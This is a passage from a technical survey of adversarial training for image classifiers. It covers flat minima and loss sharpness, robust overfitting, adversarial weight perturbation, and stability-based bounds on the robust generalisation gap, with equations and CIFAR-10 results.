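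The model works because one weight controls both the rate at which the output changes with the input, which is y, and the sharpness at a natural minimum, which is y². When the attacker forces the network to be less sensitive to its input, the loss becomes flatter in the weights as a side effect. A linear classifier has no such link, as the first section showed.

The side effect is also extreme in this model. At y = 0 the network gives the same output for every input, which adds no loss because the only target is zero. A classifier has to respond to its input to tell classes apart, so its sharpness could not fall to this level in the same way. Feng and Paudice offer the model as support for their measurements and leave a general mechanism to future work.

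### Why the measurements disagree

| Source | Training | How the source measures sharpness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Batches, cross-entropy loss, CIFAR-10 | Hessian, examples fixed | Final sharpness grows with the budget |
| Yamada and colleagues | Two MNIST classes; ResNet-18 | Loss along random directions scaled to the weights | Sharper at larger budgets |
| Xu and Zhang | Batches, momentum | Hessian, examples fixed | Eigenvalues keep growing late in training |
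| Feng and Paudice | All images at once, squared error, 1,000 images | Hessian, examples fixed | Rises, then falls far below 2/η |

Some of these results are compatible. Liu and colleagues and Yamada and colleagues compare networks trained with different budgets, whereas Feng and Paudice track the sharpness of single networks during training and compare it with the threshold. Sharpness could fall during every run and still end higher at larger budgets. This is possible in the toy model, where the limit grows with c².

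Yamada and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Prabhu and colleagues in which adversarially trained networks were sharper than naturally trained ones, but Feng and Paudice found them much flatter. The loss function could explain the conflict. With cross-entropy, the confidence effect described in the first section makes a naturally trained network look flat at the end of training. Squared error doesn't have this effect. For a linear model, its Hessian is $xx^\top$ however well the model fits, so natural training stays sharp and adversarial training can end up flatter.

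Liu and colleagues divided the eigenvalues by the loss at random weights, which does not correct for confidence at the end of training. A fairer comparison would measure both kinds of network at the same confidence, or train both with the squared error on the full data set.

The step size probably explains part of the difference from Xu and Zhang. Feng and Paudice kept η constant, so the stability threshold, 2/η, stayed fixed. Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises this threshold tenfold. With momentum the formula differs, but the threshold is still inversely proportional to the learning rate. After the cut, the weights can move into sharp regions that were previously unstable. The late growth in eigenvalues may therefore be partly due to the learning-rate schedule, and natural training would show the same effect. One test would be to cut the step size during full-batch adversarial training,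 after sharpness has started to fall, and see whether sharpness rises again.

Feng and Paudice's networks have hundreds of weights per training image and are trained with perturbation budgets of at most half the usual 8/255, so they can probably fit their adversarial examples closely. It is less certain whether sharpness also falls when a network trains on all 50,000 images at 8/255 and cannot fit them all under attack.

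## Whether flat minima explain robust generalisation

Researchers study sharpness mainly because of the conjecture that a network whose weights end up in a flat region of the loss surface should keep more of its performance on new images. Adversarial training is a good test of this conjecture because its robust generalisation gap is large. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and measured a robust accuracy of 84% on training images and 43% on test images.

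### Robust overfitting

Practitioners usually run natural training for as long as they can, since test accuracy rarely suffers, but long adversarial training can make a network less robust on test data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error on test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut and then climbed to 51.4%, while robust error on training images kept falling. They found the same pattern on every data set they tried.

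| Data set | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The final ImageNet error swung widely between epochs, with a standard deviation of almost nine points, so the size of that rise is uncertain.

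The learning-rate cut seems to trigger the overfitting, but smoother schedules did not prevent it, and none reached as low an error as the schedule with a sudden cut. Larger networks finished training more robust, but at every width the final network was clearly worse than the best checkpoint. The usual remedies for overfitting helped only partly. With a ResNet-18, the best final robust error was 55.2% with an $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights, 49.1% with mixup and 48.8% with cutout. Stopping early, at a point chosen using 1,000 held-out training images, gave 46.9%. Of the methods that Rice and colleagues tested, only adding 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier clearly improved on early stopping, and only when combined with it.

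Early stopping also accounts for some published gains in robustness. Rice and colleagues found that the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training had a robust error of 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES with the same attack and architecture. When they ran TRADES to the end of its schedule, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tracked the loss as well as the error. After the first learning rate cut, at epoch 60 of 150, the robust test loss of their ResNet-18 rose to around 4, compared with 2.3 for a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. Most of the excess came from misclassified images, although the loss also rose on correctly classified ones.

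Robust loss can fall with little change in robust error. Label smoothing, which uses soft labels, and label noise, which changes some training labels at random, give the same targets on average, and both lowered the robust loss. But the final robust error was 62.8% with plain adversarial training, 61.2% with smoothing and 56.2% with noise.

### Why a flat minimum might generalise

The training images and the test images define two loss surfaces over the same weights. If the surfaces have similar shapes but slightly different minima, the best weights for the training images are a little off for the test images. Suppose there is one weight, the training loss is a parabola with second derivative λ, and the test loss is the same parabola shifted by s. The test loss at the training minimum is then higher than its own minimum by

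$$\tfrac12\,\lambda s^2$$

A shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 at a flat minimum with curvature λ = 10, but by 5 at a sharp minimum with λ = 1,000.

The comparison assumes that both minima shift by the same amount, which need not be true. A sharper minimum tends to shift less, because the data determine the weight more precisely. In least-squares regression with one weight, n examples, noise of variance σ² and curvature λ, the expected squared shift is σ²/(nλ). The curvature then cancels out of the expected excess loss, which is σ²/(2n). Flatness can predict generalisation only where this cancellation fails, and the argument does not show that it fails for deep networks.

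Wu, Xia and Wang give a more formal version based on a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee about the average error of a network with randomly perturbed weights. Let ρ(θ) be the robust training error, and let u be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training images, the expected robust test error of the noisy network is at most

$$\rho(\theta)+\Big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(\theta+u)]-\rho(\theta)\Big\}+4\sqrt{\tfrac1n\Big(\mathrm{KL}+\ln\tfrac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}$$

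The term in braces measures flatness. KL measures how far the noisy weights are from a reference distribution chosen before training. Setting σ = α‖θ‖ makes KL a constant, so only the training error and the flatness vary between networks.

The constant is enormous at any realistic noise level. Wu, Xia and Wang write it as 1/(2α), but the formula for two Gaussians with the same variance, ‖θ‖²/(2σ²), gives 1/(2α²) when σ = α‖θ‖. With 50,000 training images, the bound's last term drops below 1 only if α exceeds about 0.013. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise of that size would be about 42 times as long as the weight vector. At any noise level where the network would still work, the bound on the error rate therefore exceeds 100%. The bound motivates a search for flat minima but cannot explain a particular network's generalisation gap.

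### Measuring flatness

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is a poor measure of sharpness for comparing networks, because rescaling the weights can change it without changing any output. If doubling the weights leaves the function unchanged, a weight change of a given size has half as much effect as before, so the second derivatives fall to a quarter. Stutz and colleagues rescaled one adversarially trained network without affecting its robustness. Its largest eigenvalue was 1,990 originally, 505 after scaling up and 7,936 after scaling down, close to the expected factors of a quarter and four. Across their networks, the largest eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness.

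They therefore measured how much the robust loss rises when the weights move by a stated fraction of their own size. Average-case flatness uses random weight changes ν:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(\theta+\nu,x+\delta),y\big)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(\theta,x+\delta),y\big)$$

Worst-case flatness replaces the average over ν with a maximum. In both, lower values mean a flatter loss, and the change in each layer l must satisfy

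$$\|\nu^{(l)}\|_2\le\xi\,\|\theta^{(l)}\|_2$$

If someone multiplies a layer's weights by ten and the rest of the network cancels the effect, the permitted changes also grow tenfold, so the measure stays the same. Each layer also needs its own limit because typical weight sizes differ between layers, and an absolute limit that barely affected one layer could severely degrade another.

Stutz and colleagues used ξ = 0.5 for random weight changes and 0.00075 for worst-case ones, because the loss rises far faster under worst-case changes. They recomputed the adversarial examples each time they changed the weights. Earlier studies held the examples fixed and found no clear link between flatness and the robust generalisation gap. Wu, Xia and Wang attribute this result to the fixed examples.

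### What the correlation covers

Stutz and colleagues compared many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Average-case flatness correlated strongly with robust test loss, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.85 and a rank correlation of 0.87. The Pearson coefficient for worst-case flatness was only 0.54. In individual training runs, the loss became sharper as soon as robust overfitting began, and early stopping selected a flatter network. Wu, Xia and Wang saw the same timing in their plots.

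The table gives some of the results. All errors are robust errors under AutoAttack. The last column is for an early-stopped checkpoint, and the others are for the end of training.

| Method | Test error | Training error | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Test error, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 43.2% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |
| AutoAugment (varied image transformations) | 54.0% | 47.9% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 53.5% |
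| Adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 43.1% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6% |
| TRADES | 56.7% | 15.8% | 0.57 | 2.25 | 53.4% |
| Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that seeks flat minima) | 58.6% | 46.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9% |
| SiLU activation | 60.0% | 5.6% | 1.71 | 4.20 | 53.7% |
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 10.7% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6% |

Across the 19 methods listed in the full version, the rank correlation between average-case flatness and final robust test error is about 0.72. The same flatness values have a rank correlation of about −0.08 with early-stopped error, so flatness at the end of training does not predict how robust a method was at its best. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest network, but its early-stopped error was more than two points worse than that of plain adversarial training.

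The correlation between sharpness and robust error on the *training* images is about −0.87, so the flattest networks are the ones that fit their adversarial training images least well. Flatness may therefore be a by-product of anything that stops a network from fitting its training set. Confidence alone could also produce the headline correlation. A network that has fitted its training images closely is confident, so its mistakes on test images have a high loss, and a small change in the weights can change that loss a lot.

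### Adversarial weight perturbation

A correlation cannot settle the matter, so Wu, Xia and Wang made flatness part of the training objective. Adversarial weight perturbation adds a second maximisation, over the weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(\theta+v,x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

In each update, the program first runs ten PGD steps on every image in the batch with the weights unperturbed. It then computes the gradient of the batch's robust loss with respect to the weights and moves each layer's weights uphill by γ times their norm. At the moved weights, it computes the gradient again on the same adversarial images and takes an ordinary descent step. Finally, it subtracts the uphill move, leaving only the descent step. Perturbing the weights adds about 8% to training time.

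The parabola example shows why this should favour flat minima. An uphill move of 0.1 raises the loss by 5 at the sharp minimum and by 0.05 at the flat one, and training penalises the raised loss. The direction of the move matters a great deal, since random weight noise had to be as large as the weights to flatten the surface to a similar degree (γ = 1, compared with 0.005 for uphill moves). Noise that large made the network hard to train.

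Weight perturbation raised the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 52.79% to 55.39% under a 20-step PGD attack. Robust accuracy at the end of training, in a run with a slightly larger γ, rose from 44.44% to 54.73%. With a WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack, weight perturbation raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training from 52.60% to 54.04% and that of TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17%. The smallest gain, from 59.53% to 60.05%, came with a method that already used extra images.

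Most of the improvement is at the end of training, when plain adversarial training has overfitted. Compared with an early-stopped network, the gain on the ResNet-18 is only about a quarter as large, but none of the other forms of regularisation that Wu, Xia and Wang compared improved on early stopping. They also found that a flatter surface does not always make a network more robust. Of the methods they plotted, early stopping gave the flattest surface but not the highest robust accuracy, because the network had only reached 60% on its training images. A network can always close the gap between training and test robustness by doing worse on its training images. Raising γ to 0.02 gave the flattest surface and smallest gap of any setting, but lowered both training and test robustness.

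Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, question whether resistance to weight changes helps at all. They varied the perturbation size γ from an eighth to eight times its default. Small perturbations improved the best robust accuracy a little, but large ones reduced it significantly, which they attribute to the network using capacity to resist weight changes. They then computed the weight perturbation from only some of the images in each batch. Using images with a low adversarial loss eliminated robust overfitting, while using images with a high loss did not and made the network less robust.

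Yu and colleagues conclude that weight perturbation works by stopping the network from memorising adversarial examples on which its loss is already low. Wei and colleagues saw networks lose cross-class features at the same stage of training as this memorisation. Yu and colleagues' method computes the perturbation only from images whose loss is below a threshold. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised the best robust accuracy from 55.54% with ordinary weight perturbation to 58.55%. Those figures come from PGD attacks and probably overstate the method's benefit. In another of their CIFAR-10 comparisons, it gained 4.3 points over ordinary weight perturbation under PGD, but only 0.8 under an attack that maximises a wrong class's score relative to the correct class's instead of the cross-entropy loss.

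The experiment with selected images doesn't rule out flatness as the cause, because the loss could be flat for easy images and steep for hard ones, and the overfitting happens on the easy ones. It does count against the simpler claim that tolerance to weight changes helps wherever it comes from. The results of Stutz and colleagues also count against that claim. AutoAugment never perturbs the weights, yet it had better worst-case flatness than weight perturbation, which optimises for exactly that, and the two methods had nearly the same robust error. A sharper test would compare networks with equal robust training loss and equal confidence but different flatness.

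### Flatness without adversarial examples

If flat minima caused robustness, natural training that seeks them should produce robust networks. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains on unperturbed images against the worst small change in the weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(\theta+\Delta,x),y)\big]$$

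Adversarial weight perturbation applies the same idea to the robust loss, with a separate limit for each layer.

In a linear classifier, changing the weights can have the same effect on the loss as changing the image. With the logistic loss, an attacker who moves an image x by up to ε in $\ell_2$ norm can raise the exponent by up to ε‖w‖. Moving the weights w by up to γ‖w‖ can raise it by up to γ‖w‖‖x‖. The two increases are equal when ε = γ‖x‖. A CIFAR image with every value at 0.5 has an $\ell_2$ norm of 27.7, so changing the weights by 0.5% is equivalent to an input budget of 0.14, a little over a quarter of the usual 0.5.

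SAM protects less than this. It chooses one weight change for a whole batch, and a change that raises the loss on one image can lower it on another. Its limit γ in the formula above is also a fixed length, so the equivalent input budget is γ‖x‖/‖w‖, and training can shrink this budget by increasing ‖w‖. SAM should still give some robustness, and *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which sharpness-aware training improved robustness without adversarial examples.

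Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, extend the exchange to general networks using a first-order approximation. Let $J_x$ and $J_\theta$ be the matrices of derivatives of the output with respect to the input and the weights. Their theorem implies that if the loss stays low for every weight change up to size Γ, it also stays low for every input change up to

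$$\Gamma\,\frac{\sigma_{\min}(J_\theta)}{\sigma_{\max}(J_x)}$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest singular values, taken at the least favourable image. A steep dependence on the input makes this radius small. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network had a local Lipschitz constant 16 times that of the adversarially trained one, so the same flatness would guarantee it much less robustness. The implication also requires a low loss on each image separately, whereas SAM lowers the average. Over 50,000 images, an average increase of 0.001 could hide an increase of 50 on one of them.

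### Flat and confidently wrong

Walter and colleagues worked out what flatness consists of in a network's last layer. Let φ(x) be the features that enter this layer, w its weights and $p_j$ the probability of class j. For the cross-entropy loss on a single image, their measure of relative sharpness is

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

The sum is the many-class version of the factor p(1 − p) in the linear model, and it goes to zero as the network's predicted probability for any one class approaches 1, even if that class is wrong.

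To connect this with attacks, they note that a small change in the features has the same effect on the scores as a small change in the last layer's weights. If φ has Lipschitz constant L and length at least r, moving the image by δ changes the weights, in effect, by a fraction of at most Lδ/r. They conclude that for a network at a minimum of the loss,

$$\ell(x')-\ell(x)\ \le\ \frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa\;+\;\text{a term in }\delta^3$$

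Lower sharpness would then guarantee a larger radius within which the loss barely changes, up to a limit set by the cubic term.

They tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by multiplying its last-layer weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. The larger factors flattened the loss. Along the path of a weak attack, the loss of the flattest versions hardly rose until a "take-off point", then rose sharply. The scaling does not move the decision boundary, as in the earlier example of an overconfident linear classifier, so the true robust accuracy is the same at every factor, however flat the loss is at the original images.

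In their second experiment, Walter and colleagues tracked sharpness along a ten-step attack with a budget of 8/255. Sharpness rose to a peak, which they identify with the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. The attack had moved the image into a wide, flat region where the network was confidently wrong, which they call the "Uncanny Valley". They conclude that flatness gives robustness near the points where it is measured but not across the whole region an attacker can reach.

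### The dispute over the local guarantee

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that even the local guarantee has a gap in its proof. The bound has no term for the slope of the loss, on the grounds that the network is at a minimum. But at a minimum of the average loss, only the average gradient is zero, and individual images can still have large gradients that cancel one another.

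Opazo's counterexample has three training points, all with input 1. Two have the label 1 and one has the label 0, so the best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a point labelled 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times the increase of 0.000011 that the bound allows.

Contradictory labels are unusual, so Opazo also tested five trained CIFAR-10 ResNets on 2,048 test images, moving the features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For moves of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss always rose by more than the curvature term allows. At 0.1%, the missing slope term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term.

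A separate defect of κ is that the same classifier can be made to look as sharp as one likes. Adding the same vector to every row of the last layer's weights raises all the scores equally, so no probability changes, but ‖w‖² can grow without limit. Even a standard convention, fixing one class's weights at zero, doubles κ on average compared with subtracting the mean from every row. The shift would also affect the layer-wise flatness of Stutz and colleagues and the size limit in adversarial weight perturbation, because both depend on the norm of the last layer's weights. It does not change the largest eigenvalue of the last layer's Hessian.

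Opazo replaces the bound with one that keeps the slope. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D the largest distance between two rows of the last layer. For any change d in the features,

$$\ell(\phi+d)-\ell(\phi)\ \le\ \|g\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2$$

For the three-point example, this gives 0.002317, just above the true increase of 0.002316. Converting the result into a radius for images requires dividing by the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, so a sound guarantee depends on slopes as well as curvature. Flat minima may tend to have gentler slopes, as in Feng and Paudice's two-weight model, where one weight sets both the flatness and the slope, but the flatness of the last layer does not ensure gentler slopes. The repaired bound is also loose for larger changes. On the trained ResNets, it was typically 4% above the true increase for the smallest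 changes tested and 38 times the true increase for changes of 1%.

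## Algorithmic stability and the generalisation gap

Algorithmic stability measures how much the final weights depend on any one training example, whereas flatness is a property of the final weights themselves. Stability bounds the generalisation gap whatever the shape of the minimum, and several researchers have used it to explain robust overfitting.

### Replacing one training example

Let S be a set of n training examples and S′ a copy in which one example is different. Write A(S) for the weights that training on S produces, and h(θ, z) for the loss of weights θ on an example z, an image with its label. In adversarial training, h is the robust loss. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant s if, for every such pair of sets and every example z,

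$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(A(S),z)-h(A(S'),z)\big]\ \le\ s$$

where the average is over the algorithm's own randomness, such as the order in which it draws examples.

The constant s also bounds the expected gap between test loss and training loss. Draw a fresh example $z_i'$ from the same distribution, and let $S^{(i)}$ be S with $z_i$ replaced by $z_i'$. Training on S never used $z_i'$, so the expected test loss is the average of $h(A(S),z_i')$. The expected training loss on example i is the average of $h(A(S),z_i)$. Swapping the names of two examples from the same distribution changes no average, so this equals the average of $h(A(S^{(i)}),z_i')$. Subtracting gives

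$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[h(A(S),z_i')-h(A(S^{(i)}),z_i')\big]\ \le\ s$$

In 2016 Hardt, Recht and Singer bounded s for stochastic gradient descent. Suppose the loss is convex in the weights, changes at a rate of at most L as the weights move, and has a gradient that changes at a rate of at most A. Train on S and S′ from the same starting weights, drawing examples in the same order, with step sizes $\eta_t$ no larger than 1/A. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs draw the same example at a given step, and a gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two points further apart. With probability 1/n, they draw the replaced example. Each gradient then has length at most L, so the distance between the runs grows by at most $2\eta_tL$. Multiplying the expected final distance by L gives

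$$\text{gap}\ \le\ \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

after T steps. For example, with L = 1, 50,000 training images and 78,200 steps of size 0.01, the gap is at most 0.03. For non-convex losses and step sizes that shrink like 1/t, the bound is of order $T^q/n$ for some q below 1.

### How the robust loss separates two runs

The stability argument fails for the robust loss at the step where both runs draw the same example. The gradient can jump, which lets a gradient step push two nearby runs apart. Liu and colleagues bounded this jump by 2εB, where B is the rate at which the weight gradient changes with the image.

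The one-weight model from the section on sharpness shows how two runs can separate. At a budget of 1.2, its robust loss has slope −0.1 just left of θ = 0 and 1.1 just right of it. Suppose one run is at −0.001 and the other at 0.001, and both take a gradient step with step size 0.1 on the same example. They land at 0.009 and −0.109, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.118. The next step brings them back to within about 0.003 of each other, because a single weight gives them only one direction to separate in. With many weights, each step can cross a different kink, and the resulting pushes can be at right angles to one another. If they are, then by Pythagoras T pushes of length 2εBη move the runs 2εBη√T apart.

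Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, prove that growth of this order can happen. They keep the weights within a ball of fixed radius and construct a loss that is convex and smooth without an attacker. For some perturbation budget, two training sets that differ in one example then lead to weights whose expected distance is at least a constant times

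$$\min\Big\{1,\frac Tn\Big\}\,\eta\sqrt T+\frac{\eta T}{n}$$

The factor min{1, T/n} appears because the runs are identical until they draw the replaced example. The bound for natural training on the same kind of loss has only the ηT/n term. With T = 78,200 steps and n = 50,000 images, √T is about 280 and T/n is about 1.6. Both terms become small with n² steps of size $n^{-3/2}$, but for 50,000 images that means 2.5 billion steps of size $9 \times 10^{-8}$, which Xing and colleagues call impractical.

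They trace the kinks to two situations. When the network fits an example almost perfectly, the loss is nearly flat around the image, so the attacker has no preferred direction and tiny changes in the weights can redirect the attack. Other kinks depend only on the weights, such as those from the $\ell_1$ term in the linear classifier. An $\ell_\infty$ attack creates many more of these than an $\ell_2$ attack.

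The lower bound holds for some perturbation budget ε. The upper bound does not contain ε, so it stays large as ε goes to zero, even though adversarial training then becomes natural training.

### An upper bound that grows with the budget

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, put the gradient jump into the argument of Hardt, Recht and Singer. Every step on a shared example can now add up to $2\varepsilon B\eta_t$ to the distance, so for convex losses

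$$\text{gap}\ \le\ 2L\Big(\varepsilon B+\frac Ln\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

At ε = 0 this is the bound for natural training. The extra term does not contain n, so in this bound more data cannot remove it. The table evaluates the formula with illustrative values L = B = 1, 50,000 images, a constant step size of 0.01 and batches of 128 (391 steps per epoch).

| Budget ε | 1 epoch | 20 epochs | 200 epochs |
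|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 2/255 | 0.06 | 1.23 | 12.3 |
| 8/255 | 0.25 | 4.91 | 49.1 |

The bound's numerical value of 49.1 is of little use, since uniform guessing on CIFAR-10 already gives a loss of 2.3. At 8/255, the extra term is about 1,600 times the term for natural training.

For convex losses one can prove much less growth. Let d be the difference between the two weight vectors, G the difference between their gradients on a shared example, and J = 2εB the largest jump. After the step, the squared distance is

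$$\|d\|^2-2\eta\,d^\top G+\eta^2\|G\|^2$$

Convexity makes $d^\top G$ non-negative, and Xiao and colleagues show that it is at least $(\|G\|-J)^2/A$ when ‖G‖ exceeds J. With η no larger than 1/A, the squared distance then grows by at most 2η²J² per step. The total from shared examples is at most ηJ√(2T), compared with ηJT in their upper bound. In the table's last cell, this lowers 49.1 to 0.28. Their lower bound also grows like √T, so √T is the right rate for convex losses. That lower bound omits the factor min{1, T/n}, so it applies only after about one pass through the data.

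The original bound also gives a best time to stop. Adding the optimisation error, which falls as training goes on, Xiao and colleagues find that the sum is smallest at

$$T^*=\frac{D}{\eta\sqrt{2L\varepsilon B+2L^2/n}}$$

where D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. With D = 10 and the values in the table, T* is about 10 epochs at 8/255 and about 400 epochs for natural training. This fits the experience that adversarial training needs early stopping and natural training rarely does.

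### Predicted and observed overfitting

To match the theory, Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Late in training, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets. The fall looked roughly linear in T at small budgets and closer to √T at large ones.

The usual learning-rate schedule is harder to reconcile with the bound. In their other CIFAR-10 runs, the rate was 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The bound grows with the sum of the step sizes, and 95% of that sum comes from the first 100 epochs, but robust test accuracy only starts to fall at around epoch 100. So the bound starts growing ten times more slowly at about the time overfitting begins. L and B might be larger in the region the network enters after the rate is cut, where Xu and Zhang found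 that sharpness keeps growing, but the theorem uses one worst-case value of each for all weights.

Observed overfitting does not keep growing with the budget either. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, robust accuracy fell by 5.3 points between the best and last epochs at 8/255, but by only 3.2 points at 16/255. This does not refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns loss and accuracy has less room to fall at the larger budget. For the same reasons, a fall in accuracy is a poor test of the predicted proportionality.

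ReLU networks violate the theory's assumption that the natural loss is smooth. The theory attributes the difference between natural and adversarial training to kinks that the attacker creates, but a ReLU network's natural loss already has kinks, so the general bounds for non-smooth losses, which include a √T term, apply to it. Yet natural training rarely overfits the way adversarial training does. Kinks can make two training runs diverge, but evidently not always enough to cause that overfitting.

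### Training that tolerates kinks

Xing and colleagues tried to avoid the kinks by adding random noise to the weights and the images before computing each attack, since a random point rarely lies close to a kink. They prove that this improves stability for linear and logistic regression with Gaussian inputs. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, noise in the weights cut the gap between robust training and test accuracy from 19.8 to 14.6 points and raised test accuracy from 52.7% to 54.7%. These experiments used the gap itself as the measure of stability, so they cannot show that better stability caused the smaller gap.

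Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, leave the kinks in place and change the optimisation problem. Their algorithm keeps two copies of the weights, w and u. It first holds u fixed and runs ordinary adversarial training on w, with a penalty for moving away from u:

$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(w,z_i)+\frac p2\|w-u\|^2$$

It then moves u part of the way towards the resulting w and repeats. The minimum over both copies is the same as that of the original robust loss, because setting u equal to w makes the penalty zero.

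Suppose first that h is convex. The penalty gives the inner problem a curvature of at least p in every direction, and replacing one example changes the gradient of the average loss by at most 2L/n. The solution w can therefore move by at most 2L/(np), however many kinks h has. The updates to u are gradient steps on the inner minimum as a function of u. This function is smooth, so the steps do not push two runs apart. Each step on u then adds at most 2Lη/n to the distance, the same as in natural training, and the term with ε disappears.

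The proof requires a nearly exact solution to the inner problem. If w is a distance e from the solution, the bound becomes

$$\text{gap}\ \le\ L\Big(\frac{2L}{n}+2pe\Big)\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t$$

so e has to be of order 1/(pn). In the convex analysis, reaching this accuracy with stochastic gradient descent takes on the order of n² steps in total. That is the number Xing and colleagues considered impractical, and for CIFAR-10 it means about 50,000 passes through the data. The theoretical advance is greater for some non-convex losses. If adding a quadratic of curvature l makes h convex, then choosing p larger than l still makes the inner problem well behaved, and the gap is of order $T^q/n$.

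In experiments on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust test accuracy under this algorithm no longer declined late in training. The next table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with baselines that follow an earlier paper.

| Optimiser and data | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 50.80% | 51.91% |
| SGD, extra images | 58.41% | 59.45% |
| Two copies of the weights | 51.66% | 55.23% |
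| Two copies of the weights, extra images | 59.14% | 62.76% |

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues divide the generalisation gap into two parts, one from instability and one from limited data, and take as support that the gains from the algorithm and from extra images add up. Extra images add about 7.5 points with either optimiser. With or without those images, the algorithm adds about 3.3 points for TRADES and under one point for plain adversarial training. But any two improvements that work independently would add up like this. The sizes also fit the bound badly, since the term that the algorithm removes is by far the larger one in the formula, yet removing it gains less accuracy.

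The gains may not come from stability. In these experiments the step size for u was 1/(pt), which makes u the running average of successive values of w. Stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights along an ordinary training run, corresponds to p approaching zero. It reaches comparable robust accuracy, although it has no stability guarantee for losses with kinks. In the 2022 paper, averaging halved the upper bound for convex losses, which would slow overfitting but not stop it. Comparing the two methods at values of p large enough for the theorem to apply would show whether the penalty improves robust accuracy.

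### Bounds that depend on the data

Uniform stability takes the worst case over all training sets, so its bounds are the same for photographs and for random noise. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, average over training sets drawn from the actual distribution instead. For convex losses and a constant step size, their bound is

$$2\varepsilon BL\,\eta T+\frac{2\eta LT}{n}\Big(2.41\,\sigma+2\sqrt{2\varepsilon BL}\Big)+\frac{4L}{n}\sqrt{r\,\eta T}$$

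Here σ bounds how far a single example's gradient typically deviates from the average gradient, and r is the robust test loss at the initial weights minus its lowest possible value. Both depend on the data. With no attacker and little gradient noise, only the last term is left, and it grows like √T, whereas the older bound for natural training grows like T. Under attack, the leading term is the same as in Xiao and colleagues' bound, and the data affect only terms that are divided by n, which are small by comparison.

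Their non-convex bound replaces the worst-case curvature over all weights with a data-dependent quantity based on the average curvature at the initial weights, which suggests starting from a point with low curvature and low robust loss. The bound covers only a single pass through the data, but robust overfitting typically appears after about a hundred passes. A version for several passes depends on the worst-case curvature again.

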